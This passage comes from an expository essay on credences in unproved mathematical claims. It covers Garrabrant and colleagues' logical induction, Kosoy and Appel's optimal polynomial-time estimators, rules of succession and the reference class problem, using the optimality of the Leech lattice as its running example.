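Paseau points out that for some conjectures the small cases are the most likely to fail. Larger even numbers tend to have more ways of being written as the sum of two primes, so a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would most likely be small. Someone who knows this can treat the checks up to 4·10^18 as stronger evidence than the sampling argument implies.

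In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Baker changed his mind along similar lines. He still thinks the samples are biased, but now believes the bias makes the evidence stronger. Numbers up to 1,000 include an unusual share of primes, squares and numbers that are the smallest of their kind, and general claims tend to fail in such cases. He compares this to testing a supposed limit on human strength by measuring 1,000 professional athletes. The athletes are unrepresentative, but if even they stay within the limit, the claim has passed a severe test.

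This defence does not apply to ever finer bounds, where the early instances are the easiest. Each instance is a stronger claim than the last, so the instance for k = 98 implies all the earlier ones. If the Leech lattice were not optimal, the statement would fail for every k beyond some point, and people could confirm only the instances up to that point, which hold anyway. Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, could be false because of a single even number.

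Frege's point about position has less force here, because k only marks a scale. Whether 98 is even or prime makes no difference to sphere packing. But scale may matter, because wide repeating cubes allow rearrangements that don't fit in the narrow ones covered by the 2004 bound. Nobody had ruled out that these rearrangements could increase the density.

Numerical agreement is the closest parallel among the philosophers' examples. Leonhard Euler found that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … agrees with π²/6 to several decimal places, and each further digit resembles a further value of k. According to Paseau, Mark Steiner held that Euler was entitled to be confident because he also had an analogy between infinite series and ordinary polynomials that gave the same value. Without the analogy, Steiner thought, the matching digits would have given Euler little or no reason for confidence. On that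 view, an expert who knew about the kissing numbers had good reason to be confident in 2004, but a newspaper reader who knew only the gap did not.

Different background knowledge could have removed the worry about unchecked instances. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. That left only finitely many cases, and Harald Helfgott completed the proof in 2013. The counterpart for sphere packing would be a theorem that any packing denser than the Leech lattice must be denser by at least some fixed margin. An upper bound that exceeded the Leech lattice's density by less than that margin would then prove the lattice optimal. Cohn and Kumar had a result of this kind only for lattices, so for packings in general infinitely many values of k remained open.

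## Logical induction: credences as market prices

The Gaifman condition specifies what confidence must be after infinitely many checks, but no program can meet it and also converge to coherent credences. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the condition and based their logical inductors on betting instead. Several of their theorems are relevant to near-tight bounds, but all of them concern the long run.

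### Shares, proofs and traders

Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that, like the tickets in the Dutch book argument, is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Anyone may buy or sell the share at a price equal to the reasoner's credence in the sentence.

Each day, a *deductive process* adds to a list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to a shared database.

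A *market* is a program that produces a set of prices for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. She writes down credences because she hasn't worked out everything she could. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when the row of 1s is long.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares. Each day it specifies an order based on the prices, including that day's. The strategy for day n must be computable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The order must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy less and less as a price rises towards 50 cents, but it may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

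A trader does not need any knowledge of the subject. For example, one very simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

### Exploitation

A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares in every *world* that the published proofs leave open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not", and makes every published sentence true. As in Hacking's account, a world may be impossible in ways that nobody has yet discovered. A trader *exploits* the market if his net worth, across all days and all the worlds still open on each day, is bounded below but not above.

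Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, he could lose everything he has spent in some open world. After that, each share is worth $1 in every open world, so he gains 50 cents on each day's purchase. He exploits the market because his gains grow without limit, while his possible loss never exceeds what he spent before the proof.

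*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only when a proof appeared would price a sentence's provability, which is not the same as its truth. Valuing shares by worlds avoids this. Suppose nobody can prove A or B separately, but "A or B" is a theorem. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so his shares are worth at least $10. If shares paid out only on proof, they would be worth nothing.

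The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any market that satisfies it is a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such a market. It combines all the traders into one, then sets prices based on that trader's strategy.

With one trader and one sentence, the method uses a function that takes a price, adds the number of shares the trader would order at that price, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Because his order varies continuously with the price, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a price that the function leaves unchanged. At that price, he orders nothing, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so he cannot profit. The same theorem works for many sentences at once.

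Suppose one trader orders 0.6 − p shares at a price of p dollars, and another orders 2 × (0.9 − p). At 80 cents, the first sells 0.2 shares and the second buys 0.2, so their orders cancel and the price is 80 cents. Each trader still disagrees with that price, but together they cannot make money from the market.

Without continuity there might be no such price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents, sell it otherwise, and always profit. A continuous trader who switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the market can choose that price.

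The full algorithm goes through these steps each day:

1. It lists the efficient traders as number 1, number 2 and so on, and on day n it considers the first n.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy's losses beyond its budget.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b).
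4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world.

The combined trader gains less than $1 over all days. If trader k could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies would make all the same trades and gain without limit. The other copies' weighted losses total at most $2, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. This contradicts the $1 bound, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

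### Coherence and provable patterns

The proofs of most of the theorems describe a trader who would grow rich if the theorem were false. For example, every price converges. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat this forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *limit coherence*. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 5 cents each time. Similar traders force the price of a refuted sentence down to 0 and the price of "A or B" to equal the sum of the prices of A and B when A and B exclude each other.

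*Provability induction* is a guarantee about the prices of theorems that have not yet been proved. Suppose a fast program lists an endless series of theorems, one a day. Then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof will not appear for billions of days. If that price were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could keep profiting by buying one such share, waiting for the proof, and then buying another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas that he came to trust the unproved ones.

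This theorem applies to the ever finer bounds for sphere packing. Let A(k) be the statement that no packing in 24 dimensions is more than 1 + 2^−k times as dense as the Leech lattice. Every A(k) is a theorem, so the price of A(n) on day n approaches $1. The same is true of A(10^n), since a large exponent takes little time to write. A logical inductor therefore becomes nearly certain of bounds far tighter than anyone has had time to prove.

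But if each A(k) had been provable and the optimality of the lattice itself had not, the price of optimality would have settled below $1. This follows from the formal version of non-dogmatism, which says that the limiting price of a sentence is 0 only if the axioms refute it and $1 only if they prove it. The trader who enforces this starts with $1. He spends up to 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price of an unrefuted sentence went to 0, he would collect endless shares for a total of $1, and there would always be an open world in which they all paid out.

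The *Occam bounds* make the floor depend on simplicity. If κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a sentence, and the axioms do not refute the sentence, its limiting price is at least C·2^−κ, where the constant C is the same for all sentences. One way to see why is to give the trader a plan for every sentence and every whole number k, under which he buys one share if the price falls below 2^−(k+κ). All these purchases together cost him at most $1, because the numbers 2^−κ add up to at most 1. If no constant C worked, then for every K he would find some unrefuted sentence cheap enough to buy K times over. His net worth would have no ceiling. (He cannot compute κ exactly, but he can use the programs he has found so far.)

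A corresponding upper bound applies to sentences that have no proof. Neither bound helps with the Leech lattice, because its optimality is a theorem. Also, nobody has a value for C.

*Affine coherence* extends provability induction to relations among sentences. If a fast program can list linear equations or inequalities that always hold among the truth values of certain sentences, the prices on day n satisfy the nth one with an error that approaches zero as n grows. In the simplest case, exactly one sentence in each group is true. If the prices in a group add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each sentence, collect $1.10 and eventually owe $1.

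For an infinite sequence of problems with near-tight bounds, this again fixes the sum of the prices for "exact" and "not exact", but not the individual prices.

### Frequencies and the gap as a signal

How the market divides its credence between the candidate value being exact and being inexact depends on the record of similar problems. Suppose a fast program can write out an endless series of problems, each with proved bounds and a candidate value. If the candidate is provably right every time, provability induction applies, and the market's price for the claim that the candidate is right approaches 1 as the series goes on.

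Euler's sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 belongs to a family of this kind. With fourth powers the sum is π⁴/90, with sixth powers it is π⁶/945, and a known rule gives a candidate value for every even power. Partial sums give arbitrarily tight bounds on each value. Even without access to the general proof, a market would eventually price each new case near $1 by the day it came up.

If the candidate is right only some of the time, the relevant theorem is *learning pseudorandom frequencies*. A series of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true, and no efficient way of selecting among them, even using market prices, yields a different fraction. The axioms must eventually prove or refute every sentence in the series. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. If it kept falling to p − 0.05, a trader could buy at those moments and make at least 5 cents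 a share on average, while limiting his risk by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled bets.

A stronger version lets the frequency vary from problem to problem, so the market can learn to use the gap. Suppose half the problems have gaps below 10^−20, and the candidate is right in 99% of these but in only 61% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 80%. A market that priced every candidate at 80 cents would look calibrated, but a trader could make an average of 19 cents a share by buying where the gap is tiny and selling the others. To avoid exploitation, the market must move its prices towards 99 cents for the small gaps and 61 cents for the rest, provided no further pattern lets a trader do better.

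The market needs no built-in rule that gaps matter, and no preset cutoff for their size. Its list of traders already includes one that sorts problems by gap, and that trader gains influence if its trades make money. This avoids what the LessWrong commenter called cheating, but no theorem about frequencies can guarantee that the gap affects prices before the market's record includes such a bound closing completely.

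The theorems on calibration also have to allow for the order in which problems arrive. *Recurring calibration* concerns the sentences that the market prices in some range, say between 79 and 81 cents, assuming there are infinitely many. If the fraction of them that are true converges, its limit lies in that range. Otherwise, the fraction still comes arbitrarily close to the range again and again. The proof uses a trader who spreads a dollar's worth of trades over a long run of underpriced sentences, so that a persistent error in the average price yields a fixed return. Infinitely many such traders, each starting on a later day, would exploit the market.

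The fraction may fail to converge when sentences are true or false in clusters. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where every sentence in a cluster is true if one remote digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, and market prices converge to it if those digits are unpredictable. But after a huge cluster of true sentences, these prices look badly calibrated. Near-tight bounds may well be clustered too. The proofs for E8 and the Leech lattice used the same approach, so counting them as two independent successes would exaggerate the evidence.

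*Unbiasedness from feedback* gives a stronger guarantee when a fast program can work out the answer to each problem before the next prediction is due. In that case, the average difference between price and truth goes to 0. The trader in the proof bets a small fixed fraction of its wealth on each problem and closes the position once the answer is known. The trader's gains compound if the market has a persistent bias, and the trader can never lose more than its initial dollar. For the guarantee to apply to conjectures that take twelve years to settle, the predictions would have to be more than twelve years apart.

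### One isolated problem

All of these guarantees require an infinite sequence. The linear programming bound for sphere packing appears to be exact in only four dimensions, so it doesn't provide one. One could include the Leech lattice in a broader sequence of mathematical problems with tight bounds, but the theorems would still not determine the price of a claim about the lattice on any particular day.

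Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general form of this, called *closure under finite perturbations*. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, they take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to 0. A trader can make only a finite profit from this mistake. If he could make unlimited money afterwards, he could also have done so in the original market, by trading as though the prices on day 23 had been 0.

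Two logical inductors can therefore price the optimality of the Leech lattice at 1 cent and 99 cents respectively on every day up to day 10^40. Neither violates the criterion, whatever bounds anyone has proved by then, though both prices must eventually approach $1. Even non-dogmatism applies only in the limit, because a logical inductor can give an open conjecture a price of exactly 0 on day 23 and recover later.

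The algorithm produces definite prices even if the criterion is too weak to determine them, but those prices depend on the order of the algorithm's list of traders. Suppose a trader buys every candidate value whose gap is small. If it is number 1 on the list, it has a great deal of influence in the early days. If it is number 1,000, its weight starts below 2^−1000, and it may take an extremely long time to have a noticeable effect on prices. The order of the list plays much the same role as a Bayesian prior, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not argue for any particular order.

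### A grid too coarse for the gap

The theory also covers quantities, which matters here because a bound is a fact about a quantity. For any number X that the axioms define and place between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value on day n as

E(X) = (1/n) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/n) + P(X > 2/n) + … + P(X > (n − 1)/n)],

where each P is that day's price. This adapts a standard formula, on which the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives the chance of exceeding each value. The sum replaces the curve with n steps, each 1/n wide. Even in a world where every comparison has the correct answer, the result can be wrong by up to 1/n.

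Let X be the proportion by which the best packing in 24 dimensions is denser than the Leech lattice. The 2004 bound limits X to between 0 and 1.65·10^−30. Suppose that on day 1,000 the market prices reflect this bound but give the lattice only a 50% chance of being optimal. Then "X > 0" costs 50 cents and all the other sentences in the sum cost nothing, so the expected value of X is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. This is about 3·10^26 times the largest value that the bound allows. The steps in the sum do not become as narrow as the range allowed by the bound until about day 6·10^29.

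The expected value is a poor guide long before then, but the market can still price individual sentences about the gap. "X = 0" and "X is at most 10^−40" are short, and each can have a reasonable price on an early day. Once the bound is known, one can also rescale the quantity by dividing the excess by 1.65·10^−30. The result lies between 0 and 1, so on day 10 the formula already divides the gap into ten parts. Garrabrant and colleagues call their choice of one extra step per day fairly arbitrary, and the theory does not seem to depend on it.

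Still, when the bound improves from 10^−3 to 10^−30, the prices of many sentences about larger values of X fall to 0, but no theorem requires the price of "X = 0" to rise by any given amount just because the interval is smaller. A finer grid would not change this.

### Zhang's theorem and the twin primes

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper by asking how much Zhang's theorem should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. What does the theory imply about this? Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. By April 2014, James Maynard and the large online collaboration Polymath had lowered that bound to 246.

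For each even number h, consider the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly h. Zhang's theorem implies that at least one of these claims is true for an h below 70 million, which leaves about 35 million candidates. The later bound of 246 leaves 123. Coherence requires the limiting prices of those 123 claims to add up to at least $1. But a market could satisfy this by pricing the claim for 246 at $1 and the claim for 2, the twin prime conjecture, at almost nothing.

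Conditional prices come closer to an answer. Suppose that before Zhang's proof the market prices the twin prime conjecture at 80 cents and Zhang's weaker statement at 90. The conjecture implies the weaker statement, so its price conditional on that statement is 80/90, or about 89 cents. Updating on Zhang's proof by Bayes' theorem would therefore raise the conjecture's price by about 9 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the axioms with that sentence added. Zhang's statement is a theorem, so adding it does not change what follows from the axioms. The original and conditional markets are thus both logical inductors for the same theory. The criterion permits a rise to 89 cents when the proof appears but does not require one.

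Another theorem is that, over a long series of sentences, today's price must come to equal today's expectation of the price on a chosen later day. Otherwise, traders could profit from predictable rises and falls. For example, if the market gives a 10% chance to a proof like Zhang's appearing within a year, and expects such a proof to raise the twin prime conjecture's price from 80 cents to 89, it must expect the price to fall to 79 cents if no such proof appears. This is because 0.1 × 89 + 0.9 × 79 = 80. The absence of such a proof would therefore be weak evidence against the conjecture.

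None of this determines the 80 and the 90, or how far the price should move when the bound falls from 70 million to 246. The theory defines precisely what it would mean for the reaction to be consistent with the market's other prices, but it doesn't answer the opening question of how large the reaction to one theorem in one year should be. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute the twin prime conjecture, the theory doesn't determine even its limiting price, except that it must lie strictly between $0 and $1.

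### No computable rate of convergence

A guarantee about the long run would be more useful if one knew how long the run had to be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can supply this information in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and compute a day after which the sentence, if it is a theorem, always costs more than $1 minus the margin. One could then test any sentence for provability by running two searches side by side:

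- The first looks for a proof.
- The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program computed, on which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not a theorem, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. Either way, we learn in finite time whether the sentence is a theorem. But no program can decide which sentences follow from the axioms of arithmetic, so no program can compute the day.

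The result rules out a single computable rate for all theorems, but particular kinds of sentences may still have useful rates. For any logical inductor, the price of the optimality of the Leech lattice stays above 99 cents after some day, but by closure under finite perturbations, another logical inductor can take arbitrarily long to reach that price.

Speed also depends on how much computing the market does in a day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to converge, but they leave its size as an open problem. They describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by trying sets of fractions until one works, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. Using linear-time traders instead of polynomial-time ones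 would make the market faster, but the market would learn fewer patterns.

The criterion was still a standard reference ten years later, when Levine presented it in its original form in September 2026 as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program could consult the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates". If the agent meets only one such program, that price has the same weakness as a price for the Leech lattice. The theorems on frequencies would apply over an endless series of similar opponents.

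Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more practical version. One could choose a limited subject, use a collection of very fast traders, and find approximate prices with ordinary machine-learning optimisation methods. They wrote that whether such a market would learn logical patterns well was an empirical question. For near-tight bounds, the collection could include a trader that uses only the gap, and the designer would have to decide how much money it starts with. With few settled cases to learn from, that decision would largely determine the price of the next conjecture.

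## Estimators defined over a class of problems

A logical inductor has to do well over an endless series of days. Another way to judge credences is to measure how far a method's answers are from the truth, on average, over a large collection of questions. This approach suits near-tight bounds if the problem belongs to a collection of similar ones. For an isolated problem like the Leech lattice, somebody has to choose the collection, and the choice can determine the answer.

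### The Benford test

The Benford test uses a sequence of rapidly growing powers of 3. The first is 3^3, or 27, the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is the tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s mentioned earlier. For each number, a method gives a credence that the first digit is a 1. It passes if its credences approach log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103, as the sequence goes on.

A number begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of its decimal logarithm is between 0 and log₁₀ 2. Each successive power of 3 adds log₁₀ 3, about 0.4771, to the logarithm. Because log₁₀ 3 is irrational, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 30.1% of them fall in the required range. Among the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with a 1.

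Nobody has proved that the numbers in the test behave like typical powers of 3. Garrabrant and colleagues think it likely, and note that other fast-growing sequences that obey Benford's law would also work. In a reply under *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a forum post about the test, the author says that anyone who doubts this can substitute any sequence they believe is pseudorandom.

A program could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into it, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It concerns sets of sentences that the axioms can prove or refute and that a fast program can recognise. Such a set is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if it is pseudorandom, much as in the theory of logical induction, but with an explicit margin for error. Let r be the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that a program W selects, and let K(W) be the length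 of W in bits. For some constant c, every W and every m from 3 upwards must satisfy

|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

The margin shrinks at the same rate as the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses converges to its probability. Longer programs get a wider margin because there are so many of them that some will select an unusual subset by chance. A method passes the general test if its credences approach p on every irreducible pattern.

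The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues answers question number N by comparing the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It scores each candidate as follows:

1. It takes a short program Y that selects the sentence in question, and uses Y as a test.
2. It tries each short program X that also selects the sentence, and uses X as a reference class. It finds the frequency of true sentences among those that both X and Y select, as far as it can settle them in the time available.
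3. It gives X a penalty, which is either the length of X or the misfit between the candidate and the observed frequency, whichever is larger. The misfit grows with the number of settled sentences and is smaller if Y is long.
4. It keeps the X with the lowest penalty for each Y. The candidate's score is the highest of these penalties over all the tests.

The algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301. The score of the candidate 0.301 stays below some fixed number, because the pattern can serve as X against every test. For the candidate 0.5, let the pattern serve as the test Y. Any short X then selects a part of the pattern, where the frequency is close to 0.301, so the misfit keeps growing as more sentences are settled. A long X is penalised for its length. For large enough N, 0.5 therefore scores higher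 than 0.301 and is not returned.

Garrabrant and colleagues also derive a result about single theorems. Putting two negations in front of the claim that the Leech lattice is optimal, then four, then six, produces a sequence of equivalent sentences. Since the claim has a proof, the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the algorithm's credences in these sentences must approach 1. They do so because the algorithm has more computing time for later sentences and can use it to prove the earlier ones. The result does not depend on the size of the gap between the bounds, and it allows any credence in the original claim.

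### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) begins with a bet about a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. The bettor can't factor the number in her head, but she can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, and ruling out the three divisors raises the chance to about 22% (6% × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4). At 10 to 1, any chance above 9% makes the bet worth taking, so she accepts. She loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

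Her estimate was still a good one, in the sense that someone who used the same method on many such numbers would do well. Kosoy and Appel turn this idea into a definition with three parts:

- A function f gives the correct answer to each question, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
- For each size k, a probability distribution specifies how likely each question is to come up.
- An estimator is a program that answers within a time limit, which is some fixed power of k.

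An estimator P is optimal if, for every rival Q that obeys the same kind of limit,

average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(k),

where the averages are over the questions of size k and the allowance ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. Different versions of the theory define "negligible" differently.

When error is squared, the best estimate for each of a group of indistinguishable questions is the fraction of them whose answer is "yes". If that fraction is 30%, an estimate of 0.3 for each question has a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5 and 0.30 for an estimate of 0.

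Cryptography provides an example. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it can be used to construct yes-or-no questions about the hidden input that no efficient program answers noticeably better than chance. Kosoy and Appel prove that always answering 1/2 is then an optimal estimator, although every question has a definite answer. The licence plate example does not fit their definition, because fast programs can test whether a number is prime. An optimal estimator would compute the answer, and would give 22% only under a stricter time limit.

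They prove two main existence results. The first is that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if the program may use *advice*, a short string that depends on the size of the questions and the time available but not on the particular question. The advice contains the best short program for questions of that size, but there may be no way to compute the advice.

The second result removes this drawback for problems where a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, even if the questions are hard to solve on their own. The estimator generates a batch of solved questions, tries all short programs on them, and applies the one with the smallest squared error to the real question. Both results use a fairly forgiving definition of "negligible". A negative result in the same paper shows that an optimal estimator need not exist without advice.

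Kosoy and Appel also prove a form of calibration, provided the estimators may use enough advice. For the questions to which an optimal estimator gives a value between a and b, the average correct answer also lies between a and b, to within √(ε/α). Here α is the share of the distribution those questions make up, and ε is again negligible for large k. If ε is 10^-6 and the questions make up a tenth of the distribution, the margin is about 0.003. If they make up only a millionth, the margin is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

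A more general version of the theorem applies to any group of problems that an efficient rule can pick out, such as those with a gap below 10^-20. An optimal estimator can be badly biased on such a group only if the group is rare.

### One constant has no distribution

Both accounts would support a version of the 2004 inference if there were a suitable supply of problems. For example, a program might generate optimisation problems with the same record as in the logical induction example, where the candidate was right in 99% of the half with tiny gaps and 61% of the rest. An estimator that always gives 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 or 0.61 according to the gap has an error of about 0.124. The first is therefore not optimal. An optimal estimator has to use the gap whenever another efficient estimator could noticeably reduce the error by using it.

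The best packing density in 24 dimensions is a single constant, and it has no distribution. If all the probability is put on that one question, the best estimator is a program that prints the correct answer, 1. Such a program already existed in 2004, although nobody could have proved it correct. Kosoy and Appel make the same point when they explain that they require optimality only for large k because any program can have finitely many answers stored in it.

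Making the dimension the size of the question doesn't help. Let f be 1 if the linear programming bound is exact in dimension k and 0 if it is not. Each k then has only one question, so one bit of advice can store the answer. Kosoy and Appel's negative result covers this kind of problem. An optimal estimator without advice must do as well as any estimator with a fixed amount of advice, so its error must become negligible. If no efficient program can compute the answers, no optimal estimator without advice exists. Under this theory, a credence like 0.95 is therefore never the best available answer to a series of such questions.

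Kosoy and Appel are cautious about open conjectures for another reason. They contrast a bet on whether 7614829 is prime, which can be settled in a known amount of time, with the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle that claim, or whether a proof exists, and they find it much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability. Likewise, nobody knew in 2004 how long it would take to settle a bet on the Leech lattice, or whether a proof existed.

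### Twenty successes out of twenty

In practice, someone who wants a number will collect similar problems and count how often the candidate value was correct. The LessWrong commenter who suggested supplying a class of objects had this in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that this person finds 20 settled problems with near-tight bounds, and that the candidate value was correct in all 20.

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, it gives the next trial a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 20 successes in 20 trials, that is 21/22, or about 95%. Harold Jeffreys's common alternative adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which gives 20.5/21, or about 98%. Laplace's rule reaches 99.9% only after 998 successes without a failure.

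The rule still ignores the gap, so it gives 95% for a gap of 10^-3 and for one of 10^-30. Letting the estimate depend on the gap would fix this. A better scale than the gap itself is d = log10(1/gap), which is roughly the number of digits to which the two bounds agree. It is 3 for the first gap and 30 for the second. A linear rule based on the gap itself would hardly distinguish the two, because they differ by only about 0.001.

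Suppose all 20 earlier problems had gaps of about 10^-3, so that the odds of exactness at d = 3 are 21 to 1. The table shows how several rules extend this figure to the gaps that Cohn and Kumar proved for E8 and the Leech lattice.

| Rule | Gap 10^-3 | Gap 10^-14 (E8) | Gap 10^-30 (Leech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, ignoring the gap | 21 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| Odds proportional to d | 21 to 1 | 98 to 1 | 210 to 1 |
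| Odds rise by 10% per digit | 21 to 1 | 60 to 1 | 275 to 1 |
| Odds double with each digit | 21 to 1 | 43,000 to 1 | 3·10^9 to 1 |
| Odds rise tenfold with each digit | 21 to 1 | 2·10^12 to 1 | 2·10^28 to 1 |

Under every rule except the first, confidence rises as the gap shrinks, as it should, but the 20 successes give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another. The last rule corresponds to the even prior in the earlier Bayesian calculation, where the odds were inversely proportional to the gap. The second rule behaves like the slowly falling prior. Choosing how the odds depend on d is therefore much the same as choosing a prior.

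Estimating the rate of increase from data requires failures. Suppose there are 20 more problems with gaps of about 0.1, and that the candidate was right in 10 of them. Laplace's rule gives even odds at d = 1 and 21 to 1 at d = 3, so the odds rise by a factor of about 4.6 per digit. If this continues to d = 30, they reach about 10^19 to 1. But if the candidate had been wrong in one of the problems with gaps of 10^-3, the odds there would be 10 to 1, and the same calculation would give 3·10^14 to 1 for the Leech lattice. One case changes the result by a factor of almost 50,000 because the calculation extrapolates a trend observed over two digits across another 27.

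A steady trend also has no ceiling, so the estimate would keep rising with extra computer time. One can add a ceiling or include computer time in the estimate, but 20 or 40 cases can hardly test these additional choices. With no settled cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for every gap, and whoever designs the rule must supply any dependence on the gap.

### The reference class problem

Choosing which problems to count is an instance of the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach in 1949. An individual case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data may not determine which frequency to use.

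Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 people paid to get in. Nine of the 10 scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether one counts him as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian.

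The puzzle has a definite answer. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make 11 people, but only 10 paid, so somebody must be both, and that can only be Alfred. The example is meant to show a conflict between frequencies, but it also shows that a deduction can make all of them irrelevant. Viazovska and her colleagues' 2016 proof did the same for the Leech lattice.

Before the proof, the Leech lattice also belonged to several classes of problems. The linear programming bound's record over dimensions 1 to 36 gives an estimate of 11%, while the imaginary class of 20 problems gives 95%. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But a class narrow enough to include only gaps near 10^-30 would have contained no other settled problems in 2004.

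Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on that argument and holds that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's credences.

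Garrabrant and colleagues respond by having the algorithm choose the class. The algorithm's test for unusual subsets resembles a condition that the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1977, that no further division of the class should change the frequency. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify Salmon's condition with finite data, because it covers every possible division. Garrabrant and colleagues need only consider divisions that short, fast programs can make, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. The language does not affect the limit over an endless pattern, but it can determine which class the algorithm uses for a single conjecture.

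Kosoy and Appel make the distribution over questions part of the estimation problem, so a question on its own has no single correct probability. They also prove that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal if an efficient program changes how much weight each question gets, though with a larger allowance for error. For example, if the new distribution keeps only a millionth of the original questions, the allowance grows by a factor of a million. The result therefore protects the estimator against moderate changes of class, but not against a switch to one rare problem.

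Roth and Tolbert argue that making many predictions reduces the problem. Suppose two models fit the available data equally well but disagree about a large group of cases. One can treat those cases as a new reference class and look at the outcomes. If one model gives them an average probability of 90%, the other gives them 60%, and 88% turn out true, the second model is wrong and needs correcting. Repeating this removes the large disagreements. The method builds on *multicalibration*, a requirement from computer science that a model's average prediction match the average outcome in each of a large collection of groups.

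Roth and Tolbert do not claim to have solved the problem for an individual case. Their method needs many outcomes from the region where the models disagree, and the number rises quickly when both models are confident. Suppose problems with tiny gaps nearly always close on the candidate value. A model that gives each of them 95% would look implausible after about 100 settled problems, since it gives 100 successes in a row a probability of only 0.6%. A model that gives each 99.9% would look equally implausible only after about 5,000.

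## Heuristic estimators and the principle that coincidences have reasons

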